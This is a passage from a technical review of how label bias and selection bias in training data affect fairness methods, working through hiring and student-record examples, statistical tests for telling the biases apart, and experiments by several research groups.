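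That success depends on conditional independence and on the equal mix of results. Suppose group 0 truly had 150 low scorers and 50 high scorers, with the same chances of being suitable as before, and selection removed half of its suitable people. Pooling would then reduce the odds by 30% for low scorers but only about 17% for high scorers, because a larger share of the low scorers come from group 0.

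Real records also contain features that reveal the group. If the applicants' records included a postcode, and each group lived in its own part of town, a learner could reconstruct the biased shares without seeing the sensitive attribute. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect. They trained decision trees on census data with and without sex as a feature. Dropping sex reduced the parity gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points on a Dutch dataset, but the gap hardly changed on an American one, going from 16.48 to 16.65. These figures do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from features that reveal sex and how much comes from true differences between men and women in the other features. Conditional independence would permit a gap that comes from true differences.

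### Labels, predictions and the people one averages over

"Demographic parity" can refer to at least three different calculations on the same data. One compares the groups' training labels, after any weighting. Another compares a model's predictions for the people in the biased records, and a third compares its predictions for an unbiased sample of the population. The table gives all three for the 400 applicants, in percentage points. A positive number means group 1 does better.

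| Data and model | Gap in training labels | Gap in predictions, records | Gap in predictions, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias, untreated | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Label bias, reweighing | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Label bias, attribute dropped | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label bias, fair model | – | 0 | 0 |
| Selection bias, untreated | 16.7 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Selection bias, reweighing | 0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Selection bias, attribute dropped | 16.7 | 5.9 | 0 |
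| Selection bias, fair model | – | 6.0 | 0 |
| Selection bias, fair model plus 0.06 in group 0 | – | 0 | −6.0 |

Under label bias, the two calculations on predictions always agree, so a practitioner can use either. They disagree for every model in the table under selection bias. Legast and colleagues found the same with real records, where each form of selection bias they introduced distorted the parity gap.

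Favier and colleagues connect this to the stage at which a method works. Pre-processing methods such as reweighing typically equalise the training labels, so they may undo selection bias. Methods that act during or after training usually equalise predictions over the biased records, which is the wrong target under selection bias. Combining the two can therefore do harm. The reweighed model has a gap of 5.9 points in the records because they contain too few high scorers from group 0, and adjusting its predictions to close that gap would undo a successful correction.

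Computing the gap over an unbiased sample avoids the problem, and the sample needs only features and group membership, not labels. Favier and colleagues use this to explain an earlier simulation by other researchers, in which a method that measured its gap on unbiased, unlabelled data still worked under selection bias while other fairness methods did not. A zero gap over everyone does not prove that a model is good, since predicting 0.5 for all 400 applicants also achieves it, but it is informative when combined with the odds relation.

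A practitioner who knows that selection affected only group 0 needs to find the factor by which to multiply that group's recorded odds. Over all 200 members of group 0, only a factor of 2 gives an average prediction of 0.5, and it yields the fair model. Getting the same average over only the 150 members in the records takes a factor of about 2.9, which gives predictions of 0.27 and 0.85, both too high. A tax office with a selective register of fraud cases still knows everyone who receives a benefit, and could compute a model's gap over all of them. An employer cannot do the same because it has no list of the people who never applied.

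## Two small hiring datasets: testing which bias could have produced the data

Choosing the right correction requires knowing which bias distorted the data, but datasets rarely include that information. Favier and colleagues ask how much of it a practitioner can infer from the data alone. For three of the four combinations of bias and assumption, they derive a condition that the recorded data must meet. If the data fail to meet it, that combination cannot have produced them.

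The paper uses two invented datasets of candidates as examples. Each candidate has a sex, a degree and a positive or negative label. If a positive label means that a firm hired the candidate, the true label would be whether the candidate was suitable.

| Candidates hired | Bachelor's | Master's | PhD | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, men | 0 of 10 | 24 of 32 | 21 of 21 | 45 of 63 |
| First dataset, women | 0 of 20 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 10 of 37 |
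| Second dataset, men | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 50 of 90 |
| Second dataset, women | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 40 of 90 |

For now, treat these shares as exact probabilities and not as estimates from a small sample.

### Equal base rates and wrong labels

Suppose that the same share p of men and women is truly suitable, and that label bias caused the difference in the records. As before, u is the chance that the process flips a favourable label in a group, and v is the chance that it flips an unfavourable one. The recorded share of favourable labels is then 1 − u among people who are certain to be suitable, v among people who are certain to be unsuitable, and in between for everyone else. So the highest recorded share for any degree in the group, M, is at most 1 − u, and the lowest, m, is at least v.

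Label bias does not change anyone's features, so the group's overall recorded rate, r, is a simple average:

r = (1 − u) · p + v · (1 − p)

Since 1 − u is at least M, r is at least M · p. Since 1 − u is at most 1 and v is at most m, r is at most p + m · (1 − p). Solving both inequalities for p gives

(r − m) / (1 − m) ≤ p ≤ r / M

Each group has an interval of this kind. If the base rates are equal, p is the same for both groups, so the two intervals must overlap.

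In the first dataset, the men's lowest share is 0, their highest is 1 and their overall rate is 5/7, so their interval is the single point 5/7. The women's lowest share is also 0, but their highest is 2/3 and their overall rate is 10/37, so their interval runs from 10/37 to 15/37, or about 0.27 to 0.41. The intervals do not overlap, so label bias cannot have produced this dataset from equal base rates. In the second dataset, the men's interval runs from 1/3 to 5/6 and the women's from 1/6 to 2/3, so they overlap between 1/3 and 2/3. Favier and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every shared base rate p in the overlap, some label bias would have produced exactly these records.

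The first dataset fails the test because the firm hired everyone in some groups and no one in others. The process flips labels without regard to a person's degree, so any errors should appear at every level of education. But the firm hired all the men with a PhD, so it cannot have rejected suitable men at random, and it hired no men with a bachelor's degree, so it cannot have hired unsuitable men at random. The men's labels must therefore be right, and 5/7 of the men must be suitable. The firm hired two in three women with a PhD, so it overlooked at most a third of suitable women. Correcting for that raises the women's rate from 10/37 to no more than 15/37, well below the men's 5/7.

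If each group contains some people who are certain to have one label and some who are certain to have the other, both intervals shrink to points, and the test can succeed only if the recorded rates were already equal. Favier and colleagues conclude that label bias goes with uncertain predictions, and suggest that poor performance by an ordinary model may be a sign of label bias. Poor performance is weak evidence on its own, since a model also predicts poorly if the features contain little information about the label.

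The derivation assumes that 1 − u is larger than v, meaning that suitable people are still more likely than unsuitable ones to have a favourable record. Favier and colleagues say that this loses no generality, but it does if the process reverses the labels in only one group. For example, the first dataset would be consistent with equal base rates if the firm had rejected every suitable woman and hired about 95% of the unsuitable ones. Few people would believe that, so the test is still useful.

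### Conditional independence: a line or a ratio

Suppose instead that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be suitable. Under label bias, each group's recorded shares are a linear function of the true shares, which are now the same for both groups. The women's recorded shares must therefore be a linear function of the men's. If you plot one point for each degree, with the men's recorded share on one axis and the women's on the other, the points must lie on a straight line.

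The first dataset passes the test. Its points, with the men's share first and the women's second, are (0, 0), (3/4, 1/2) and (1, 2/3), so the women's share is two thirds of the men's at every degree. Since the men's labels cannot contain errors, the only plausible explanation is that the firm rejected one in three suitable women. The true chances of being suitable would then be 0, 3/4 and 1 for both sexes.

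This combination could not have produced the second dataset. Women with a bachelor's and women with a master's have the same recorded share, 1/3, so under this combination their true chances must be equal. Men with a bachelor's and men with a master's must then also have equal true chances, but their recorded shares differ (1/3 and 2/3).

This test needs at least three different feature values, because a straight line passes through any two points. The 400 job applicants in the earlier example had only low and high test scores. All their labels were correct, but selection bias left the share recorded as suitable at 0.11 for low scores and 0.67 for high scores in group 0, and at 0.20 and 0.80 in group 1. Label bias could have produced the same shares by marking 8% of group 1's unsuitable applicants as suitable and about 15% of group 0's suitable applicants as unsuitable, so the dataset passes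 the test for label bias.

Selection bias multiplies a group's odds by a constant, so under conditional independence the men's recorded odds must be the same multiple of the women's at every feature value. Even data with only two feature values can violate this rule, because one multiplier has to fit both. In the 400-person example, selection bias makes group 1's odds twice group 0's at both scores. Label bias makes them 2.25 times as high for low scorers and 6 times as high for high scorers, which rules out selection bias.

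The first hiring dataset fails the odds test. Men with a master's have odds of 3 and women have odds of 1, so the multiple would have to be 3. But men with a PhD have infinite odds, and three times the women's odds of 2 is only 6. Favier and colleagues therefore construct a modified version whose odds equal the shares in the first dataset:

| Modified first dataset | Bachelor's | Master's | PhD |
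|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 0 of 10 | 30 of 70 | 10 of 20 |
| Men's odds | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Women hired | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 20 of 50 |
| Women's odds | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Wherever the odds are above zero, the men's are 1.5 times the women's, so the dataset passes. Favier and colleagues meant to modify the second dataset too, but the table they print is identical to the original. The second dataset fails with or without the modification. In the printed table, men and women have equal odds with a bachelor's or a PhD, but with a master's the men's odds are four times the women's.

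### Missing people can explain any difference in rates

The remaining combination is equal base rates with selection bias. Here the only requirement is that the ratio between the two groups' overall recorded odds equal the ratio between their selection factors, the constants δ that multiply each group's odds:

(men's recorded odds) / (women's recorded odds) = δ for men / δ for women

As long as each group has both kinds of label, some pair of factors always satisfies this equation. (The formula that Favier and colleagues print has the same term above and below the line in its last fraction, which is a slip.)

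In the first dataset, the men's overall odds are 45/18, or 2.5, and the women's are 10/27, a ratio of 6.75. If selection did not affect the men and no unsuitable women are missing, the records lack about 57 suitable women. If selection did not affect the women and no suitable men are missing, the records lack about 103 unsuitable men. Other combinations of missing records could also explain the ratio, and the true base rate could be anything between 0 and 1.

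The features in the data cannot rule out selection bias, because nobody knows the features of the missing people. Label bias leaves everyone in the data, so the degrees a group's members hold constrain its true base rate. Under selection bias, the missing women could have held any mix of degrees that would explain the observed data. To reject selection bias, the firm would need outside information, such as a count of the applications it received.

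The table shows how the three datasets do on all four combinations.

| Combination | First dataset | Second dataset | Modified first dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates, label bias | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Equal base rates, selection bias | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Conditional independence, label bias | Passes | Fails | Fails narrowly |
| Conditional independence, selection bias | Fails | Fails | Passes |

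The conditions are necessary for a combination but do not establish it, so Favier and colleagues go too far in their 2024 follow-up when they write that the bias can be confirmed purely from the recorded probabilities in three of the four combinations. Data without any bias also pass both tests for conditional independence if that assumption is true, because the two groups' shares are then identical. The first dataset could also be an accurate record of a world where women with a given degree are less often suitable than men. The 400-person records with selection bias pass all four tests.

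Calders (2024) is more cautious in keynote slides, saying that biases cannot be detected unambiguously and that people need to supply assumptions about the ideal world and the biasing process. The tests can check whether those assumptions are consistent with the data.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) re-examines real university admissions records. Earlier researchers had rejected the charge of unfairness by assuming that no unobserved factor distorted the comparison. The reanalysis drops that assumption and applies a set of inequalities as a statistical test. It finds very strong evidence that the data satisfy the inequalities, and it too concludes that the available data cannot determine whether admissions were fair.

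### The same records, different hiring decisions

Even when a combination passes, many different biasing processes may fit the data. For example, three processes produce exactly the shares in the second dataset, each starting from equal base rates for men and women. In the first, the firm hired every suitable candidate, plus a third of the unsuitable men and a sixth of the unsuitable women. In the second, it hired no unsuitable candidates but rejected a sixth of the suitable men and a third of the suitable women. In the third, the labels are right but 36% of suitable women are missing from the data.

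| True chance of being suitable | Men, bachelor's | Men, master's or PhD | Women, bachelor's or master's | Women, PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the recorded shares are right | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Unsuitable people hired | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Suitable people rejected | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Suitable women missing | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Suppose the firm wants to hire everyone with at least a 50% chance of being suitable. If it had been hiring unsuitable people, or if suitable women are missing from the data, it should hire men with a master's or a PhD and women with a PhD. If it had been rejecting suitable people, it should also hire women with a bachelor's or a master's, who make up 60 of the 90 women in the data.

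None of these processes changes the order of candidates within a group, so the firm could implement each policy with one threshold for men and another for women. On the recorded shares, the thresholds for men and women would be 0.67 and 0.58 if the firm had hired unsuitable people, 0.42 and 0.33 if it had rejected suitable ones, and 0.50 and 0.39 if suitable women are missing from the data. Favier and colleagues point out that the data alone do not determine which thresholds are right.

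You could narrow the choice by also assuming that at least one degree guarantees suitability and another rules it out. The highest and lowest recorded shares in each group would then equal 1 − u and v exactly. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) uses the same extremes to learn from labels with unknown error rates, by estimating the highest recorded probability of each label. In the second dataset, the assumption about degrees would put the true base rate at 2/3 for men and 1/3 for women, so equal base rates and label bias could not both be true.

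In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) instead vary the assumed label errors and check which conclusions still hold. They study COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The available label is rearrest, which misses people who reoffend but are never caught. In the main analysis, they assume that only white defendants reoffend without being caught, to represent how much more often white offenders escape arrest than Black ones.

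If such hidden reoffenders make up 12% of white defendants, the two groups have equal rates of reoffending. Yet for most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low risk scores, the differences in COMPAS's error rates were larger than those measured on arrests, even though critics had blamed these differences on unequal base rates. Fogliato and colleagues did not need to assume that the label errors were independent of the features. They note that the data alone generally cannot rule out even extreme cases, such as all the hidden reoffenders having the highest scores.

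### Small samples and more complicated biases

The tests require exact recorded probabilities, but a real dataset only provides estimates. If the firm in the first dataset had hired seven of the nine women with a PhD instead of six, the three points would no longer lie on a line. A practitioner would have to allow for some deviation, but then the biases become hard to tell apart. In the modified first dataset, a straight line through the points for a bachelor's and a PhD predicts that the firm hired about 29 of the 70 men with a master's, and it hired 30. That difference of less than one person is the only evidence against label bias under conditional independence. Even if the other shares were known exactly, the dataset would need about 7,000 men with a master's for the difference to reach two standard errors.

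Favier and colleagues suggest a looser version of the tests for trained models. You switch the sensitive attribute in each person's record and compare the model's scores before and after. A high linear correlation between the two scores would be consistent with label bias under conditional independence, while a high correlation between their odds would be consistent with selection bias. With each degree weighted equally, the correlation between men's and women's shares in the second dataset is only 0.5, so the looser test still detects the mismatch with this form of label bias. But in the modified first dataset, the correlation is 0.9997 between the shares and 1 between the odds, so no practitioner could tell the two biases apart this way.

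Another weakness of the interval test is that it depends on the most extreme predictions. With many features, some combinations will almost always have a recorded probability close to 0 or 1, and an overconfident model will add more. Each of these extremes makes label bias look less likely. In the first dataset, all ten men with a bachelor's were rejected, but that would still happen one time in twenty if their chance of being hired were 26%.

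Real datasets also tend to have several biases at once. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 benchmark datasets that involve a concrete decision. They judged that 69% had labels that were a poor proxy for the outcome of interest and 85% had selection bias. They also checked whether an organisation's other policies affected the outcome. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default. By their count, 92% of the datasets had at least two of these three problems.

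If label bias and selection bias can act together, the tests for conditional independence become much weaker. With three degrees, any recorded shares will pass as long as both groups rank the degrees in the same order. This is because the flip rates can be set to match the lowest and highest shares in each group, and the selection factor can then be adjusted to match the middle share.

The most serious limitation is the assumption that bias does not depend on the features. Favier and Calders show that, without this assumption, some biasing process can turn any fair distribution of labels into any recorded one, a proof they call almost tautological. Bias that depends on a feature could simply explain the second dataset. Suppose the true chances of being suitable are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 for both sexes, and the firm undervalues master's degrees held by women, rejecting half of the suitable women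 who have one. This is label bias, and the fair distribution satisfies both conditional independence and equal base rates. But the dataset fails the test for conditional independence with label bias because the firm is prejudiced about only one degree. A failed test may therefore mean only that the bias was more specific than the theory allows.

This explanation also affects the remedy, because it implies that women with a master's should rank above women with a bachelor's. Both have the same recorded share, so no threshold can separate them. Favier and Calders prove that group thresholds can reproduce every optimal fair decision only if bias never reverses the order of two people in the same group. *From Implicit to Explicit Assumptions* (Favier and Calders, 2025) argues that choosing the correct model may be difficult unless practitioners state such assumptions openly.

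*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looks for label bias in another way, by tracing a model's mistakes on test cases back to the training examples that contributed most to them. Its experiments use handwritten digits and chest X-rays with deliberately flipped labels. The method still requires correct labels for the test cases. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* lists reliable detection of label bias as a task for future research.

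### When to leave out the sensitive attribute

If conditional independence is true, a fair model doesn't need the sensitive attribute, so leaving it out of training is a natural remedy. Favier and colleagues present their line test as a guide to when this could work. In the first dataset, pooling men and women gives predictions of 0 for a bachelor's, 0.70 for a master's and 0.90 for a PhD. If one in three suitable women had the wrong label, the true chances are 0, 0.75 and 1. The women's recorded shares are 0, 0.50 and 0.67, so the pooled predictions are much closer to those true chances.

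The remaining error depends on how many women hold each degree. When only suitable women's labels are wrong, the pooled prediction for people with features x is

(true chance) × (1 − u × share of women among people with features x)

Women hold 20% of the master's degrees and 30% of the PhDs, so with u at one third, the predictions are 7% and 10% too low. The redlining effect would be strongest if a combination of features belonged only to women. The prediction would then be a third too low, the same as with the sensitive attribute included.

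Legast and colleagues found this remedy among the best for both label and selection bias in many of their experiments with student records. It reduced accuracy only when label bias affected most of the dataset, as in a science course where the group with distorted labels made up 82% of the students. They expect it would have worked less well if the other features had been more closely related to the sensitive attribute.

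They attribute the success to the label being independent of the sensitive attribute in the original data, and cite Favier and colleagues as recommending the method when base rates are equal. But Favier and colleagues base their argument on conditional independence, which equal base rates do not guarantee. If the firm in the second dataset had been hiring unsuitable people, the true chances for candidates with a master's would be 0.50 for men and 0.20 for women, even though the base rates are equal. A model without the sensitive attribute would have to give both the same prediction.

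Leaving out the sensitive attribute is therefore defensible when there are good reasons from outside the data to believe that it adds no information about the true label once the other features are known. The remaining features should also reveal little about group membership, and the affected group should not dominate the data. Passing the line or odds test is a useful check, but it cannot establish conditional independence. An organisation can keep the attribute for audits while withholding it from the model, which answers the common objection that the usual fairness measures cannot be computed without it.

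## Experiments that train on biased data and score on unbiased data

Researchers can rarely tell from recorded data which bias distorted them, so such data are a poor basis for judging whether a method has corrected it. A better test uses two versions of the same data, a biased one for training and a less biased one for scoring. Researchers can add the bias themselves or look for a dataset that already has two sets of labels. Only two of the nine earlier comparisons of fairness methods that Legast and colleagues list used data with both a biased and a fair version.

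The 400 job applicants from the earlier example show what can go wrong when the test data are biased too. Suppose half of group 0's suitable people are recorded as unsuitable, and compare two hiring rules:

| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hire all high scorers | 72.5% | 80% |
| Hire only group 1's high scorers | 77.5% | 65% |

An evaluator who has only the records would prefer the rule that hires nobody from group 0. The fair rule would also appear to violate equalized odds, with a false positive rate of 40% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. The true rate is 20% in both groups. Group 0's rate looks higher because 40 of its 60 apparent false positives are suitable people wrongly labelled unsuitable.

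If those suitable people are missing instead of mislabelled, the fair rule's accuracy and error rates are the same on the records as in the full population. But the rule hires 40% of the group 0 members who remain in the records and 50% of group 1, so the evaluator would see a 10-point parity gap that does not exist among all applicants.

### Six classifiers on simulated data

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan used a Bayesian network to simulate people for whom they knew both the true label and a biased copy of it. The sensitive attribute was independent of the features and the true label, so equal base rates and conditional independence both held. One parameter controlled the amount of label bias and another the amount of selection bias.

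They also used the COMPAS records on American defendants. For this experiment they treated the recorded reoffending labels as true and added artificial label bias. Base rates differ between the groups in these records, so they made a second version with some people removed to equalise the rates.

On each dataset they compared six models:

| Model | Training labels | Fairness correction |
|---|---|---|
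| Untreated | Biased | None |
| Reweighing | Biased | Weights on the training examples |
| Penalty on training data | Biased | Parity gap among the training examples |
| Penalty on unlabelled data | Biased | Parity gap in a separate, unbiased sample |
| Ideal | True | None |
| Random | None | Draws labels at random in the biased proportions |

Apart from the random one, all the models are logistic regressions. The two models with a penalty minimise

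prediction error + η · (average prediction in group 0 − average prediction in group 1)²

where η sets the strength of the penalty. They differ only in the people over whom they take the two averages.

Wick and colleagues measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, so 1 means parity. They measured predictive performance with a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, and does the same for negatives. They ran each experiment ten times.

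Under label bias, Wick and colleagues found that the fairer models sometimes had lower F1 scores than the untreated one when scored on the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The fairer models had higher scores on the true labels, and the difference grew as the bias increased. The same reversal appeared on the COMPAS data with equal base rates, when they held the label bias at 25% and varied the strength of the penalty. The effect was modest, since the F1 scales on the plots in their conference poster span only about 0.06.

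On the COMPAS data with unequal base rates, enforcing parity reduced performance on the true labels when label bias was small and improved it only when the bias was large enough. This fits the theory, which guarantees a benefit from parity only if the true base rates are equal. A practitioner who wrongly assumes equal base rates can therefore still gain from enforcing parity, but only if the labels are biased enough.

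Favier and colleagues also point out that, as label bias increases in these results, the untreated model's performance on the biased labels first falls and then recovers. They explain that extreme bias makes the recorded label easy to predict from the group alone. Similarly, in the 400-person example, the untreated model's accuracy on group 0's records falls from 80% to 69% when the process mislabels three in eight suitable people, but reaches 100% when it mislabels all of them. A model can therefore score highly on biased labels when the bias is small or when it is nearly total.

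The simulated data make it easier for the fairness methods to outperform the untreated model. The other features carry no information about the group, so the untreated model can only have treated the groups differently by using the sensitive attribute. Under label bias, leaving that attribute out would have closed the gap without any fairness method, but none of the six models leaves it out.

### Too much correction under selection bias

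In the second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and progressively lowered the probability that a training example with a positive label belonged to the disadvantaged group. The test data and the unlabelled sample had no selection bias.

The untreated model was unfair to the disadvantaged group. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data reversed the unfairness, selecting the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than the other group. The fairness scale on the poster runs up to 2.25, which suggests that the rate was about twice as high in the worst case. These three models lost predictive performance as selection bias increased, whether Wick and colleagues scored them on true or biased labels. The model with the penalty on unlabelled data kept the ratio close to 1 throughout and outperformed the untreated model on both sets of labels.

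Favier and colleagues explain the overshoot with their theorem that even the fair model has a parity gap on data with selection bias. The penalty on the training data closes that gap by raising the disadvantaged group's predictions too high for the full population. The unlabelled sample already has the right mix of features, so closing the gap there does not require this extra increase. Label bias leaves the features unchanged, so the two penalties should behave alike under it.

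Reweighing's overshoot is harder to explain. Wick and colleagues attribute it to using training-set statistics to enforce fairness, as with the penalty. But in theory, reweighing cancels the effect of selection on the relative odds of the two groups. Favier and colleagues contradict themselves on this point. They first include reweighing among the models that move away from the fair distribution, then write that it "specifically addresses selection bias while failing to address label bias, as predicted".

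The additional 20% label bias does not obviously resolve the conflict. Suppose the process mislabels one in five suitable people in group 0 of the 400 applicants, and half of those still recorded as suitable are then missing. Reweighing gives average predictions over the full population of 0.39 for group 0 and 0.43 for group 1. This falls slightly short of parity, whereas Wick and colleagues found that reweighing overshot it.

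The model with the unlabelled sample requires someone to first find a sample without selection bias, which is a practical weakness. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one referee called this a critical limitation and said it was not obvious how to gather such data. Another objected that the simulated datasets were very small and that the comparison included only one existing fairness method. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the referees found the experimental validation lacking.

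Later methods also depend on cleaner information. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) requires a small set of records from a fair distribution, which it uses to weight each biased training example. These records need fair labels as well as features, so the requirement is stronger than Wick's.

*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the clean records with predictions from a pretrained model, and adjusts those predictions because the model may be biased too. The method uses them to select examples whose labels seem reliable, then resamples these examples so that group and label become independent, to correct selection bias. It uses a separate step for each bias, as the matching proposal recommends, but the second step works only if the selected labels are fair.

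### A second simulation, where reweighing fell short

Favier and colleagues ran their own simulation with weaker assumptions. They drew each person's group and true label independently, which guarantees equal base rates. They then drew each feature from a distribution that depended on both the group and the label, so conditional independence no longer held in general.

They added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias, trained on the biased data, scored on the fair data and averaged ten repetitions. The untreated model was a random forest. They compared it with four methods:

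- Reweighing, followed by the same random forest.
- Adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second model that tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's predictions.
- The disparate impact remover, which alters each feature separately to make its distribution more similar across groups, before training the same random forest.
- Learned fair representations, which replaces the features with a new description of each person that should reveal little about the group.

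Adversarial debiasing behaved as the theory predicts for a method that equalises predictions during training. It worked best overall under label bias, but under selection bias it disadvantaged one group and predicted less well. The parity gap for learned fair representations showed a similar but weaker pattern. Favier and colleagues note that people often classify this method as pre-processing, though it works much like a method that acts during training.

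Learned fair representations also predicted poorly under both biases. *ABCFair* reports a similar problem in predicting who has public health insurance from American census records. An untreated model had an area under the ROC curve of 81.2%, where 50% is no better than chance. When the benchmark limited unfairness across several sensitive attributes, learned fair representations reached only 63.0%. A method can reduce measured unfairness by discarding much of the information needed to predict the label.

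The disparate impact remover was less affected by increasing bias than the other methods. Favier and colleagues suspect that their simulation gave it an advantage, because they generated each feature independently of the others, given the group and label, and this method also treats each feature separately. The result may therefore not hold for real data, where features usually depend on each other.

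Reweighing did poorly under label bias, as expected, but it also did worse than predicted under selection bias, which in theory it should correct. Favier and colleagues have no theoretically sound explanation for this. They guess that a random forest may respond less to the weights than other models do.

That guess is hard to reconcile with later experiments by Legast and colleagues, who also used random forests and found that reweighing improved both accuracy and fairness under one form of selection bias. Random forests may still have contributed to the poor result, but they do not always prevent reweighing from working.

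Another possible explanation comes from the theory. If selection has changed the overall rate of favourable labels, reweighing leaves everyone's odds wrong by the same factor, as in the 400-person example. This error affects both groups equally if conditional independence holds and the groups have the same mix of features, but Favier and colleagues assumed neither condition in their simulation.

For example, suppose half of each group is suitable. The features identify suitable people perfectly in group 1, but in group 0 they only separate two equally common kinds of people, those with a 40% chance of being suitable and those with a 60% chance. If reweighing leaves everyone's predicted odds at three quarters of the true value, group 1's average prediction is still 0.50, but group 0's falls to 0.43. This 7-point gap would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect learner. Favier and colleagues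 do not say whether their selection process changed the overall rate, so this remains a hypothesis. Rerunning the simulation with the correct overall rate would test it.

### Guessed and actual school results

Researchers who simulate bias can choose its form, but they can also choose data that suit their theory. In 2023, Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders published a school dataset in which the biased labels came from people. They took an existing dataset of students' backgrounds, habits and results, showed participants some of each student's features, and asked whether the student would succeed. The new dataset uses the participants' guesses as biased labels and the students' actual results as unbiased ones.

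The version in *ABCFair* has 856 students and 20 features, with the student's sex and the parents' education as sensitive attributes. *ABCFair* trained small neural networks on the guesses and applied several fairness methods at different strengths. It scored every model against both the guesses and the actual results, and averaged the scores over five random splits of the data.

*ABCFair* found that the ranking of methods reversed as well as the trade-off. Methods that combined accuracy and fairness better on the guesses did worse on the actual results. Legast and colleagues report that Lenders and Calders had seen something similar in preliminary experiments. A practitioner who chose a method by its results on the biased labels could therefore have picked one of the worse ones.

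The dataset is small, so differences between methods may be due to chance. For example, if a fifth of the students were in the test set, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. *ABCFair* plots the comparison but does not give the individual scores in the text. It also calls for more datasets of this kind.

It is also unclear how much of the reversal comes from bias between groups. The participants had limited information and would have made mistakes even without prejudice. A method that closely reproduces their guesses will reproduce those mistakes too, so a fairness method might do better on the actual results partly because it follows the guesses less closely. The mistakes probably also depend on the features, since people might, for example, underestimate a student who goes out often. The theory of Favier and colleagues excludes such mistakes.

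*ABCFair* describes the actual results as less biased, but says that some bias probably persists. They record what happened to each student, which may reflect unequal support at home or at school. They are a good standard for judging whether a guess was right, but a weaker one for judging how students would have done in a fair world.

### Adding bias to real student records

Legast and colleagues started with real student records in which men and women had similar pass rates. They treated these records as fair and distorted copies of them, which let them control the bias as in a simulation while keeping real features. One dataset covers 649 students in a Portuguese language course, and two cover 7,040 and 7,632 students in online courses in science and social science. Male students passed slightly less often in all three, so they served as the disadvantaged group.

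The experiment created label bias by lowering male students' scores, adding random noise and applying the pass mark again. At half intensity, male students lost points equal to a quarter of the range between the lowest and highest scores. This changes the labels of students just above the pass mark first, which breaks the assumption that every suitable person in a group is equally likely to be mislabelled.

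The study created selection bias in three ways. Random selection removed male students regardless of their results, and self-selection removed those with low scores more often. Malicious selection removed male students who passed and female students who failed, as someone might do to make the men look worse. Only malicious selection both fits the theory's definition closely and changes the groups' recorded pass rates in opposite directions.

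Legast and colleagues trained models on the distorted records and scored each one on both the distorted and the original versions of the test data. They tested eight corrections applied before or after training. They excluded corrections applied during training because these can select the wrong people within a group, so their experiments do not repeat the test of Wick's penalty.

Without correction, label bias was far more harmful than selection bias. Random selection had little effect beyond reducing the amount of data. On the two large datasets, self-selection had a negligible effect, and malicious selection mattered only at extreme intensities. But when Legast and colleagues removed the most predictive features, both self-selection and malicious selection made the models less fair.

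The equations for the two biases help to explain this. Suppose a male student has a 95% chance of passing and the bias affects half of the men who pass. If label bias records those men as failing, his recorded chance falls to 47.5%, and a model with a 50% threshold predicts that he will fail. If selection bias removes them from the data, his odds fall from 19 to 9.5, so his recorded chance is still about 90% and the prediction does not change. If the features were less predictive, his true chance might be only 60%, and selection bias would then reduce it to 43% and change the prediction.

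Strong features therefore protect an untreated model's decisions from selection bias, even though they widen the fair model's parity gap in the records. Trying to close that gap would make a nearly harmless bias harmful. Legast and colleagues likewise conclude that selection bias is a greater problem for evaluating models than for training them.

In the large datasets with weaker features, models trained without any male students were at least as good overall as those trained on the original records. This can work if the features predict success in the same way for both groups. It did not work on the small Portuguese dataset.

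### Methods that looked good on the wrong data

The corrections that worked best under label bias scored poorly on the distorted test data. In the science course, the two best methods on the original labels were versions of reject option classification, one aimed at demographic parity and the other at equal opportunity. This method changes a trained model's least confident decisions from unfavourable to favourable in the disadvantaged group, and from favourable to unfavourable in the advantaged group. Massaging, leaving out the sensitive attribute, and a method that enforces equalized odds after training all scored well on the distorted labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones.

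Massaging and the first version of reject option classification both aim for demographic parity, so the contrast between their results is a problem for the matching proposal. The makeup of the course probably explains the contrast. Men made up 82% of the students, and about 48% of all students passed. If the bias mislabelled half of the men who passed, the recorded pass rate would fall to about 29%. Massaging changes equal numbers of labels in each direction, so it would keep that overall rate and bring both men and women to 29%. It would do this mainly by relabelling women who had passed as having failed, and would leave most of the men's wrong labels in place. Reject option classification does not have to keep the overall rate fixed.

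In the social science course, men made up only 12% of the students. The same bias would reduce the recorded pass rate from 49% to 46%, so a method that kept this rate would do much less harm.

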